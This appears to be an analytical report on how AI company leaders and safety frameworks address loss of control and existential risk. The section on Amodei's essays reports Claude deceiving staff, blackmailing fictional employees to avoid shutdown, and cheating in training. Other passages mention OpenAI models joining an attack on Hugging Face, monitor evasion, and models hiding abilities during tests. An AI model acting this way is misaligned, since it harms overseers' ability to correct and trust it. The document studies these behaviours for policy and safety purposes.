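The first objection concerned pace. OpenAI called progress "continuous" and took comfort from this, but it also predicted that the world after AGI would differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. In forecasting, progress is continuous if it follows the existing trend, so something that doubles every month can be continuous without being gradual. The author suspected that OpenAI had confused predictable change with slow change, and pointed out that being able to predict a dangerous situation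 does not make it safe.

The second criticism was that OpenAI had left out hazards it had previously acknowledged. In 2023 the company had said that its existing alignment methods would not scale to superintelligence, because people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Yet the page offered a 2022 experiment with AI-written critiques as an example of a method that scales. The author also compared the recommended fail-safes with Altman's 2015 doubts about whether containment would work, which the page does not repeat. As part of this criticism, the author observed that OpenAI did not explicitly name human extinction.

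That observation is accurate, and the author fairly quoted the nearest phrase on the page, "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". Under the definition used here, that phrase describes an existential risk, because the loss is drastic and permanent, so the page does not omit existential risk. The phrase covers extinction, but it also covers permanent tyranny over survivors. OpenAI applied it to all three kinds of failure and introduced it in a sentence about risks ranging "from already present to speculative". A legislator could read the whole page without learning that its writers thought misaligned AI might kill everyone.

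The absence of "extinction" from the page is weak evidence of a retreat, because neither of the 2023 texts contains the word. The page does, however, lack a sentence as direct as the earlier pledge to treat the risks as existential.

The third criticism is the most fundamental, because it would still apply if OpenAI added the word. The company hoped to use more intelligent AI to help align superintelligence, and admitted that this was "not yet proven". The critic argued that an AI capable of solving alignment may also be capable of causing a catastrophe, and that nobody knows how far apart those two levels of ability are. If AI reaches the dangerous level first, people would die before the plan could help them. The critic argued that a company taking this risk has to show in advance that its plan is safe, and compared OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with advertisements in which tobacco and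 oil companies stressed the limits of science.

OpenAI was more careful than the comparison implies. It warned against assuming "alignment by default" and wrote that lessons from earlier models do not settle what will be true of later ones. But those warnings support MIRI on the key question, because they are reasons to doubt that experience with today's models will carry over to a superintelligence. OpenAI does not explain on its page why it should continue while that doubt remains.

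Another critic, Zvi Mowshowitz, argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that OpenAI treats AI as a mere tool, and that a sufficiently capable system may not stay one. The page's passage on self-replicating systems counts against that reading, though it is only one paragraph of a long page.

### From "The Gentle Singularity" to a possible slowdown

Altman (2025) published *The Gentle Singularity*, dated 10 June, on his personal blog for a general audience. It describes the 2030s as a decade of abundant intelligence and energy in which people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Altman writes that "the takeoff has started" and calls the use of existing tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their more capable successors, had alarmed him ten years earlier.

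Altman's suggested path begins with solving the alignment problem, which he defined as a robust guarantee that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term. The second step is making superintelligence cheap and widely available. But his example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own long-term wishes. A reader who knew the subject only from this essay might conclude that wasted time is the worst result of misalignment. Altman expected that "some things will go really wrong" and that society would learn and adapt, but he did not discuss mistakes that no one would survive to learn from.

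Altman's essay mentions both risks in general terms. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) went further, summing up the essay's thesis as "AI is all upside" and adding that nearly 600,000 people had read it. That summary is a reasonable description of the tone but overstates the case, because Altman also predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear.

Five months later, OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), a much more sober document dated 6 November and signed by the company. It is mainly a policy argument. OpenAI wanted almost no new regulation for systems roughly as capable as existing ones, and close cooperation between governments if superintelligence arrived too fast for ordinary institutions to handle. The company wrote that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", and that "obviously"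 nobody should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control them".

OpenAI also raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. This comes close to a condition for stopping, but the company presented it as a decision that safety research could inform and didn't say what the decision should be. OpenAI gave no test for "robustly" in its rule about control, and the rule, like the review by Meta's directors, covers only deployment.

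Loss of control is "named as serious" in this text. OpenAI mentions existential risk in general terms, without saying how large a catastrophe it had in mind.

### Three texts from the spring of 2026

OpenAI's next major policy paper was about preparing society for superintelligence. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal*, dated it to Monday 6 April and gave its length as 13 pages. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) was deliberately exploratory and meant to start a discussion. OpenAI's newsletter *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* promoted its proposals on the same theme of keeping people first.

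OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* lists economic disruption, misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and "the loss of alignment or control over increasingly powerful systems" among serious risks. It proposes plans for containing rogue AI, including cases where "systems are autonomous and capable of replicating themselves". A separate, machine-made analysis of the paper's language, with the same title (2026), also quotes that phrase and criticizes OpenAI for describing software as if it had a mind of its own. Whether or not that criticism is fair, the paper belongs under "named with a measure" because it names loss of control and proposes a response. It is unusual among these texts because it covers what to do after control has failed.

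The passage is much milder about the stakes. Without mitigation, OpenAI wrote, "people will be harmed", which is also true of badly designed ladders.

Critics attacked the paper from opposite directions. Goldman reported a charge that its ideas were cover for "regulatory nihilism". In *Welcome to the Machine*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Crews (2026) saw schemes to control AI as tools for controlling society. He placed OpenAI's passage on risk at the top of his first page.

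In *Our principles*, dated 26 April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He opened with a choice between two futures, one in which a few companies use and control superintelligence and one in which people hold that power in a decentralised way. Someone controls the superintelligence in both, whereas Zuckerberg, in a similar argument, at least allows for rule by AI itself.

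Altman mentioned "catastrophic harm", technical alignment and behaviour that will become harder to predict. He also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further". He did not say how to tell when such a period had begun or what unsolved alignment could lead to. He also left out the charter clause and the cap on returns that he had listed as restraints in 2023. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* pointed out that OpenAI had credited the document to Altman personally, and judged that something had changed since the company's earlier statements. It mentioned both risks in general terms.

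*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan for OpenAI's next phase published six weeks later, on 8 June, was more direct. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control", that automating everything would be dangerous, and that AI should not become "untethered" from people's goals. They wanted an international organisation that could make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety and alignment could keep pace.

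The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* read this as a retreat. In October 2025 OpenAI had aimed for AI that could conduct research entirely on its own by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki now expected a "significant fraction" of research to come from AI working in tandem with people. The change is limited, since the first of the three goals in their text is to build an automated AI researcher.

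In 2023, Altman and his co-authors asked for an authority that could inspect, audit and restrict any project above a threshold, in order to reduce existential risk. In 2026, he and Pachocki asked for a body that "helps coordinate" leading projects to reduce catastrophic risk, but they named no inspections or threshold. Loss of control counts as "named as serious" in the 2026 statement, but slowing "when needed" is not a condition that an outsider could check.

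### Whether OpenAI stopped mentioning the risk

| Text | Author and date | Loss of control | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine intelligence* | Altman, February 2015 | Named with a measure | Named with a measure |
| *Planning for AGI and beyond* | Altman, February 2023 | Named as serious | Named as serious |
| *Governance of superintelligence* | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, May 2023 | General mention | Named with a measure |
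| *How we think about safety and alignment* | OpenAI, 2025 | Named as serious | Named as serious, in other words |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | Altman, June 2025 | General mention | General mention |
| *AI progress and recommendations* | OpenAI, November 2025 | Named as serious | General mention |
| *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* | OpenAI, April 2026 | Named with a measure | General mention, in its list of risks |
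| *Our principles* | Altman, April 2026 | General mention | General mention |
| *Built for broad benefit* | Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Named as serious | General mention |

OpenAI still mentions loss of control in its publications, and how often it does so has not steadily declined. Its April 2026 policy paper has a more practical response to escaped AI systems than anything the company published in 2023.

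The claim is much stronger for existential risk. Neither "existential" nor "extinction" appears in the safety page, *The Gentle Singularity*, the November 2025 text, *Our principles* or the plan of June 2026. The last three use "catastrophic" instead. A catastrophe can include extinction, so the word may refer to the same danger, but the texts don't make this explicit.

The two vaguest texts since the start of 2025 are also the two that Altman signed alone, although his earlier warnings were the most explicit. His essays give a rosier account than the company's policy papers. The sample is small, though, and some labels are close calls. A stricter reader could lower the June 2026 plan's label on loss of control to a general mention, since the plan insists on human control without describing its loss.

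### The word "safely" in the tax form

OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its Form 990 for 2024, the annual tax return that US nonprofits file. People who say OpenAI has abandoned safety often cite this change.

OpenAI did not have to remove the word, and the change has some significance. Outsiders can hold an organisation to its mission statement, and dropping a word makes it harder for them to hold the organisation to what that word promised.

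The removal of "safely" from the mission statement in OpenAI's filing for 2024 is poor evidence of when or whether the company's views changed. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, opens with the public version of the mission, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which also lacked the word. In the same text, Altman promised to treat the risks as existential. The filing for 2024 therefore moved closer to wording that OpenAI already used elsewhere. In 2025, after the year the filing covers, OpenAI made human control one of the core principles on its safety page. "Safely" had also never named a danger, so a mission statement containing it would rate a general mention at best on the five-part scale.

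### Public language after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its own models had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had only just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had not yet released. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that experts thought the models might have reached a level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for a temporary pause in development.

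Altman talked about more than danger that month. Fortune reported on 27 July that he was finally looking past superintelligent AI and thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about "what is the next thing". The remark does not show that he took that month's security failure lightly, but its mood is closer to that of *The Gentle Singularity* than to that of the plan he had published in June.

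Pachocki was more sombre in his essay *An Alien Mind*, published by 8 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes the essay's central judgement that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Altman reposted the essay and called it important.

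Pachocki's judgement is more specific than anything on the 2025 safety page, because he named two unsolved problems and drew a conclusion about speed. But the phrase "for much longer" leaves room for OpenAI to continue at full speed for now, and he did not say for how long. The Next Web found the line odd coming from the head of research at the company releasing products fastest.

OpenAI published a companion piece to the essay, a research post with internal measurements of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Fortune explained that the pairing mattered because some researchers hope self-improving AI will find new ways to achieve alignment, while many safety experts fear that its other abilities will advance faster than alignment does. Pachocki was warning about the second possibility while his company reported progress towards the self-improvement that could cause it.

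In a later policy text, OpenAI repeated his call for extreme caution and promised to build voluntary standards with other leading developers, with or without government support. It also promised to advocate international approaches to "preserving human control" and to deciding when development "should slow or stop". OpenAI accepted that its models might improve more slowly as a result.

The word "stop" goes beyond Altman and Pachocki's June plan, which mentioned only slowing. They had called for an international means of slowing development five weeks before the attack, so the idea could not have come from the attack, though the attack may have made the company more willing to state the sacrifice involved. OpenAI still left the conditions for slowing or stopping to future international agreement, and it named no finding about its own models that would lead it to stop on its own.

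## Anthropic, Google and Microsoft: who names the risk, and how

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described how AI might kill everyone in more detail than Altman or Zuckerberg has in anything published since 2023, but his best-known essay is about what happens if AI goes well. At Google, the plainest statements about the risk come from the leaders and researchers of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, while Sundar Pichai, who runs the parent company, talks mostly about opportunity. Human control is the central theme of Microsoft's main text on the subject, an essay by Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of its Microsoft AI division.

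### Amodei's essay on what could go right

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the world "if everything goes right". He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works alone for days or weeks, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Most of the essay is about what such a system could do for health, poverty, government and work.

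Amodei opens with four reasons why he and Anthropic usually talk about risk and would go on doing so. He argues that market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's actions can change the risks. He adds that an AI company that dwells on benefits can look like a propagandist, that its leaders can start to sound like prophets, and that radical predictions tend to come across as science fiction. His separate reason for writing about the benefits is that people need hope as well as fear.

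Amodei's essay counts as a general mention of both loss of control and existential risk. He writes that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be, and later places unaligned AI outside the essay's scope: "if we have an unaligned AI, we're back to talking about risks". Zuckerberg's 2025 letter has no similar statement. Amodei's readers know that his predictions depend on AI being aligned, even though he assumes that it will be.

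### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei dealt with the condition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a much longer essay of January 2026. He asks readers to imagine that they are a national security adviser and that a country of 50 million geniuses has just appeared. The first worry he lists is "autonomy risks", his term for AI systems acting on aims of their own. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the important question is whether it would.

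Amodei rejects two confident views of the risk. One is that AI will do only what its developers train it to do, so it has no more reason to attack anyone than a robot vacuum cleaner does. Amodei replies that AI systems have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. The other is that disaster is inevitable, because training on many different tasks teaches a model that power helps with nearly all of them, and so it comes to seek power everywhere. Altman made a similar argument in 2015. Amodei objects that the inevitability argument assumes a model has one fixed goal, when Anthropic's researchers have found that models absorb a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from.

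His own argument needs fewer assumptions. Models develop strange behaviour for many reasons, and some of it will be both persistent and destructive. As models become more capable, that behaviour could go from harming individuals to threatening humanity. Even without a desire for power, a model might decide to exterminate people because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game where it wins by defeating everyone else.

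Amodei supports this with experiments on Claude, Anthropic's model. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived and undermined the company's staff. When it was told that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown. Researchers also told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, apparently decided that it was a bad person, and began behaving badly in other ways. The researchers solved this by inviting it to cheat, so that cheating no longer implied anything about its character.

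Critics call such experiments artificial because the researchers set up situations that invite bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain the same traps without anyone noticing, and that the cheating experiment used real production training environments. His reply gives good reason to take the results seriously, but they show only that such behaviour can happen. His claim that misalignment has "a measurable probability" goes further than the experiments, none of which measured how likely a catastrophe is.

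Amodei also answers the argument for relying on many competing systems, which Zuckerberg made seven months later. He points out that rival developers train their models in similar ways, so their safeguards may all fail together. His other objections are shared models and attacks that are hard to defend against.

Amodei proposes four defences. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document describing the values and character it should have. The company's goal for 2026 was for Claude to almost never go against the spirit of that document. Its researchers also study the computations inside models for signs of deception that tests would miss. The company monitors models in use and publishes the problems it finds. Finally, Amodei wants laws, starting with ones that require developers to disclose what they know.

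The essay counts as "named with a measure" for both risks, although none of these defences is a condition for stopping. Amodei wanted light rules at first and stronger ones if stronger evidence of danger emerged. But he also warns that some training failures may become evident "only … when it is too late". If so, a government that waits for strong evidence may not get it until the catastrophe happens. He accepts that risk because he thinks heavy rules without evidence would provoke a backlash and discredit safety law.

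### From disclosure to a slower pace

By June 2026, Amodei wanted more than disclosure. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he was calling for mandatory tests for several dangers, including loss of control. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework accompanying his essay, proposed a law requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and use independent evaluators.

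On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as misaligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

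He put the possible damage from the botnet at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would exceed the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues give as an example of a catastrophe, but it is far less severe than the exterminations he had described in January. He expected the damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails. The nearer and more measurable example was probably better suited to persuading governments, but it made the danger sound recoverable.

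Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that even an extra year or two spent on today's models could greatly reduce the danger. His case depends on today's models resembling the dangerous ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over. MIRI raised the same issue in its criticism of OpenAI.

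The plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to the first:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. They check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models.
- AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

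According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the outside evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. Infobae considered the measure serious but limited, because it lets outsiders check what Anthropic does without slowing the company down. In September, Amodei made slowing down conditional on other companies and governments.

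Dario Amodei wants evaluators for a reason that affects how far anyone can rely on a company's own account of risk. Anthropic's model and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei also acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, whereas Zuckerberg had not mentioned Meta's.

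Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, attacks Amodei's comparison of evaluators at Anthropic to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. A bank takes its supervisors seriously because the government can punish it, whereas an evaluator at Anthropic cannot impose a penalty. Publishing an embarrassing finding might still drive away customers or recruits, but only if people outside the company care enough to act on it.

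### Replies from other companies

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express, but they did not all endorse the same thing. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks.

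Elon Musk's first reply was "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that this did not commit him to any specific policy. Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do much less to prevent loss of control, since an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack.

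Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. Zuckerberg dissented. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a polemic hostile to Anthropic, he told the labs to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. This fits his August essay, in which coordination among a few powerful companies is close to his greatest fear.

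### A second essay and a six-week delay

Anthropic slowed one part of its work before anyone else agreed to do the same. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced several steps the company had taken alone. The largest was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from data.

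UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused the delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it judged its safety and security work inadequate in January. Anthropic itself decides what counts as adequate, although outsiders can check the date.

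Anthropic also began a voluntary trial in which a new model that advances the frontier may not help improve its successor for 14 days after training. Safety and security researchers can still use the model during that time. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one, which addresses the danger Amodei had named in September, that self-improvement could outrun human control. He wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

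Amodei's other proposals to Congress include giving officials the power to block training as well as release. This matters because neither Meta's review of release criteria nor OpenAI's rule about deployment covers internal use. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) called the plan more detailed than proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but reported that some experts and legislators wanted an outright ban on superintelligence. UA.News reports that, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

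Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that AI can be made safe. He adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the most direct promise to stop in the company texts discussed so far, and one of the hardest to check, because it applies only if Anthropic's leaders change their beliefs.

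In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. Amodei does say that keeping control depends on careful training, the ability to look inside a model, and developers' willingness to hold it back. These are reasons to think that better work lowers the risk, but they do not establish that the best available work lowers it enough.

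### Pichai and Google DeepMind

In February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, Sundar Pichai said the biggest risk could be missing out. He was speaking to governments about investment and adoption, and his remark ranks a lost opportunity above every other danger from AI. For someone who believes AI could cause extinction, that ranking is hard to defend, because extinction is permanent, while a country that adopts AI late can catch up. Pichai may have been referring only to the choices governments faced at the time.

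A year later, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he called AI the biggest platform shift of our lifetimes. He said its benefits were not guaranteed, and that people had to pursue it boldly and approach it responsibly. The call for responsibility is a general mention of risk, like Zuckerberg's "novel safety concerns".

Pichai acknowledged the danger in June 2025, when Lex Fridman asked him on his podcast about the chance that AI destroys human civilisation. He said that the underlying risk was pretty high, but that he was optimistic because humanity would rise to meet it, with people cooperating more as the threat became clearer. He had not told his Paris audience this four months earlier.

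Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, raises the subject more regularly. In an April 2025 interview for the American television programme *60 Minutes*, he said his two main worries were people using AI for harmful ends and whether humans could keep control of AI systems as they became more autonomous and powerful. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of AI companies, counted him among the prominent leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

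Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, held this view long before AI companies had safety policies. In a 2011 interview on the online forum LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Both men signed the 2023 extinction statement, but Pichai did not.

### Google DeepMind's paper of 2025

Google DeepMind discusses the risk most fully in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research paper of about 145 pages that Rohin Shah and 29 colleagues, including Legg, published in April 2025. They address harms large enough to affect humanity significantly, and give existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as a clear example. They group the risks by the source of the harm.

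| Area of risk | What goes wrong | Example | Place in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user gets the AI to do harm that its developer does not want | A criminal uses it to attack a power station | A main subject |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that its developer does not want | It gives answers that convince its human checkers, knowing that they are false | A main subject |
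| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | It overloads a power line that it did not know needed repair | Left mostly to ordinary safety engineering |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and AI systems interact badly, and no single one is at fault | Institutions hand decisions to AI until nobody directs them | Set aside as a problem for institutions and norms |

The division is based on intent and knowledge. The same blackout could belong in any of the first three rows, depending on whether a user wanted it, the AI knew about it, or neither was true. The distinction is useful for engineers because each case needs a different remedy. Controls on who may use a model can stop a criminal, but they do little about a model that is working against its developer.

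Shah and colleagues proposed two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model to have the right aims. They then treat it as an employee who might be disloyal, restricting its access and monitoring its actions to limit the damage if the training failed. The second defence is important because it does not assume that the first has worked, but it weakens as models get better at recognising and evading the monitors.

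Shah and colleagues planned for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, which they thought plausible by 2030. They saw no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing human ability, and thought this was a serious possibility to prepare for. Because people struggle to supervise a system that understands more than they do, Shah and colleagues wanted to use AI to help supervisors spot errors, for instance by having one model criticise another's answers.

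OpenAI has made a similar bet, and MIRI's objection, that an AI this capable may already be dangerous, applies to both companies. Shah and colleagues also assumed that AI would improve without large, sudden jumps, which would let developers test each method on slightly weaker systems first. If that assumption is wrong, supervisors could face a system far more capable than any they had tested the method on.

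### Whether the paper fills the gap in Google's public message

The paper is strong evidence that people at Google understand loss of control and are working on it. It would be unfair to call the company as a whole silent on the risk, especially since Google DeepMind also has a safety framework that covers some of the same ground.

A research paper is a poor substitute for a statement from the parent company, though. Pichai decides how much Google spends on AI and how fast it puts models into its products. Shah and colleagues proposed methods for making AGI safe, but they don't make those decisions and did not promise that Google would wait for the methods to work. A minister who heard Pichai in Paris or New Delhi would have no reason to look for a long technical paper from a subsidiary.

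By setting structural risks aside, Shah and colleagues also left out most passive loss of control. This kind of loss is most closely connected with Google's products, since billions of people already use them to search, write and plan, and it would follow from the rapid adoption that Pichai urges on governments.

The paper could fill the gap if Pichai adopted its conclusions in his own speeches or plans. If he told a summit in one sentence that Google takes the possibility of losing control seriously and would delay a model its researchers could not supervise, he would do more for that audience than the 145-page paper does.

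### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Mustafa Suleyman published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025, when he announced a new team at Microsoft to build superintelligence. Microsoft had just renegotiated its agreement with OpenAI and could now pursue AGI on its own. Suleyman had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and his book from the same year, *The Coming Wave*, is largely about how hard it is to contain powerful technologies.

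In the essay, Suleyman separates containment, which means keeping a system secure and under control, from alignment, which means making it care enough about people not to harm them. He asks how anyone could do either with a system designed to keep getting smarter than humans, and writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer. Developers would also have to keep such a system contained and aligned indefinitely. The essay counts as "named as serious" for loss of control, and it is as frank as anything in OpenAI's texts of the same period. Suleyman emphasizes control much more than extinction.

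Altman and Zuckerberg mostly propose to make superintelligence safe by aligning it or distributing it, while Suleyman proposes to build a more limited kind. His humanist superintelligence would work on particular problems, always in the service of people, and would not be unbounded or highly autonomous. His leading example is medicine, where an AI could diagnose far better than any doctor without being able to run a company or write its own successor.

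Limiting what a system can do is sound in principle, because a narrow system would have fewer ways to escape and less reason to try, but the abilities may not stay separate. A model that can plan a course of treatment, read the research literature and coordinate a hospital's staff already has many of the skills a more general system needs. Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion to help them learn and work, which would not be a specialist system. He does not name a level of autonomy or self-improvement that Microsoft would refuse to exceed.

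Competition would put pressure on such limits. If another company's unrestricted system were better at diagnosis, hospitals might buy it instead, and Microsoft would have to choose between keeping its limits and keeping those customers. In December 2025 Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that could run away from people. If this condition for stopping is read together with his essay, the essay's treatment of loss of control rises to "named with a measure". But the essay also suggests that any superintelligence might be able to run away, so the promise, taken literally, could rule out the project his team was formed to pursue.

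### What naming the risk changed

Anthropic's stated plans changed the most. After Amodei described extermination in a January 2026 essay, the company mainly continued research it had already begun. The outside evaluators, the 14-day wait and the delay in pretraining came later, after the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration he saw over the summer. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. Events and evidence probably did more than the essay to bring about these changes, but Amodei had committed himself in the essay to the view that stronger evidence would call for stronger action.

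Even these changes have been partial. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more powerful models on 9 November. Freedom Bunker quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, as saying "we called for pacing, not pausing". The article also reports that Anthropic later held back new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better, but this restraint addresses the risk from users more than loss of control.

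The same article points out that Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed the pretraining delay in October and described it as a protection against theft of the model's weights. In the November essay, Amodei gave alignment as a second reason. Both can be true, but the earlier account makes it unclear how much worries about control contributed to the delay. There are also doubts about the evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that they have had less access than employees because companies want to protect their intellectual property, and Freedom Bunker says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative about the speed of the company's progress.

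The people at Google who name the risk have changed its research more visibly than its plans. Hassabis supported pacing in September, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Pacing as Amodei defines it allows releases to continue, so these do not prove that Hassabis was insincere. But Google has not matched the pretraining delay, and Pichai's summit texts give governments no reason to expect that it would.

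Microsoft's plan takes account of the risk from the start, because Suleyman made limits on autonomy part of what the company says it will build. A customer or regulator could test that claim if Microsoft published what each system may do without approval, whether it may modify itself, and who can switch it off.

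## How company safety frameworks treat loss of control

In a safety framework, a company has to turn a general worry into rules for a particular model. Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay does not refer readers to Meta's framework, and Pichai's remarks in Paris gave listeners little reason to look for Google's. The latest frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all cover loss of control in some form, while several of the letters do not. Over the same years, however, four of the five companies weakened their promises about what they would do if a model proved too dangerous.

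### From a named risk to a decision

The evaluation group METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR later counted twelve developers that had published one.

Most frameworks follow the same steps. A developer first names a risk, such as its model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes how the harm would come about: someone with an undergraduate science degree asks the model for help, gets past the steps that usually defeat amateurs, and releases the weapon. The developer uses this description, called a threat model, to identify which ability matters. It can then set a threshold, such as significant help to a person with basic training, and test whether the model reaches it. If it does, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions and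 protection against theft of the model. Someone with authority then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for an imaginary developer, which divides the process into identifying, analysing and accepting risks.

These steps are poorly suited to loss of control. In the weapons case the danger comes from the model's user, but here the model itself may work against the people testing it. If it recognises a test, it can behave well until the test ends or hide what it can do. Safeguards that begin at release may also come too late, because companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. It therefore matters whether a framework covers internal use, and whether its threshold depends on what a model can do or on what it tends to do.

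Outside rules partly determine which risks companies' safety frameworks cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign the code must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Several of the newest frameworks use almost the same list, so a company may include loss of control as much because of a regulator as because of its own judgement.

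### Anthropic: sabotage and automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Two of its four thresholds cover most of the risks that loss of control refers to, although none of the four has that name.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A system reaches it when people rely on the system heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is at least moderately able to pursue goals and conceal its actions. The test is whether such a system could plausibly commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic asks what the system could do if someone had directed it towards that goal, deliberately or by accident, so the threshold depends on ability, not evidence of bad intent.

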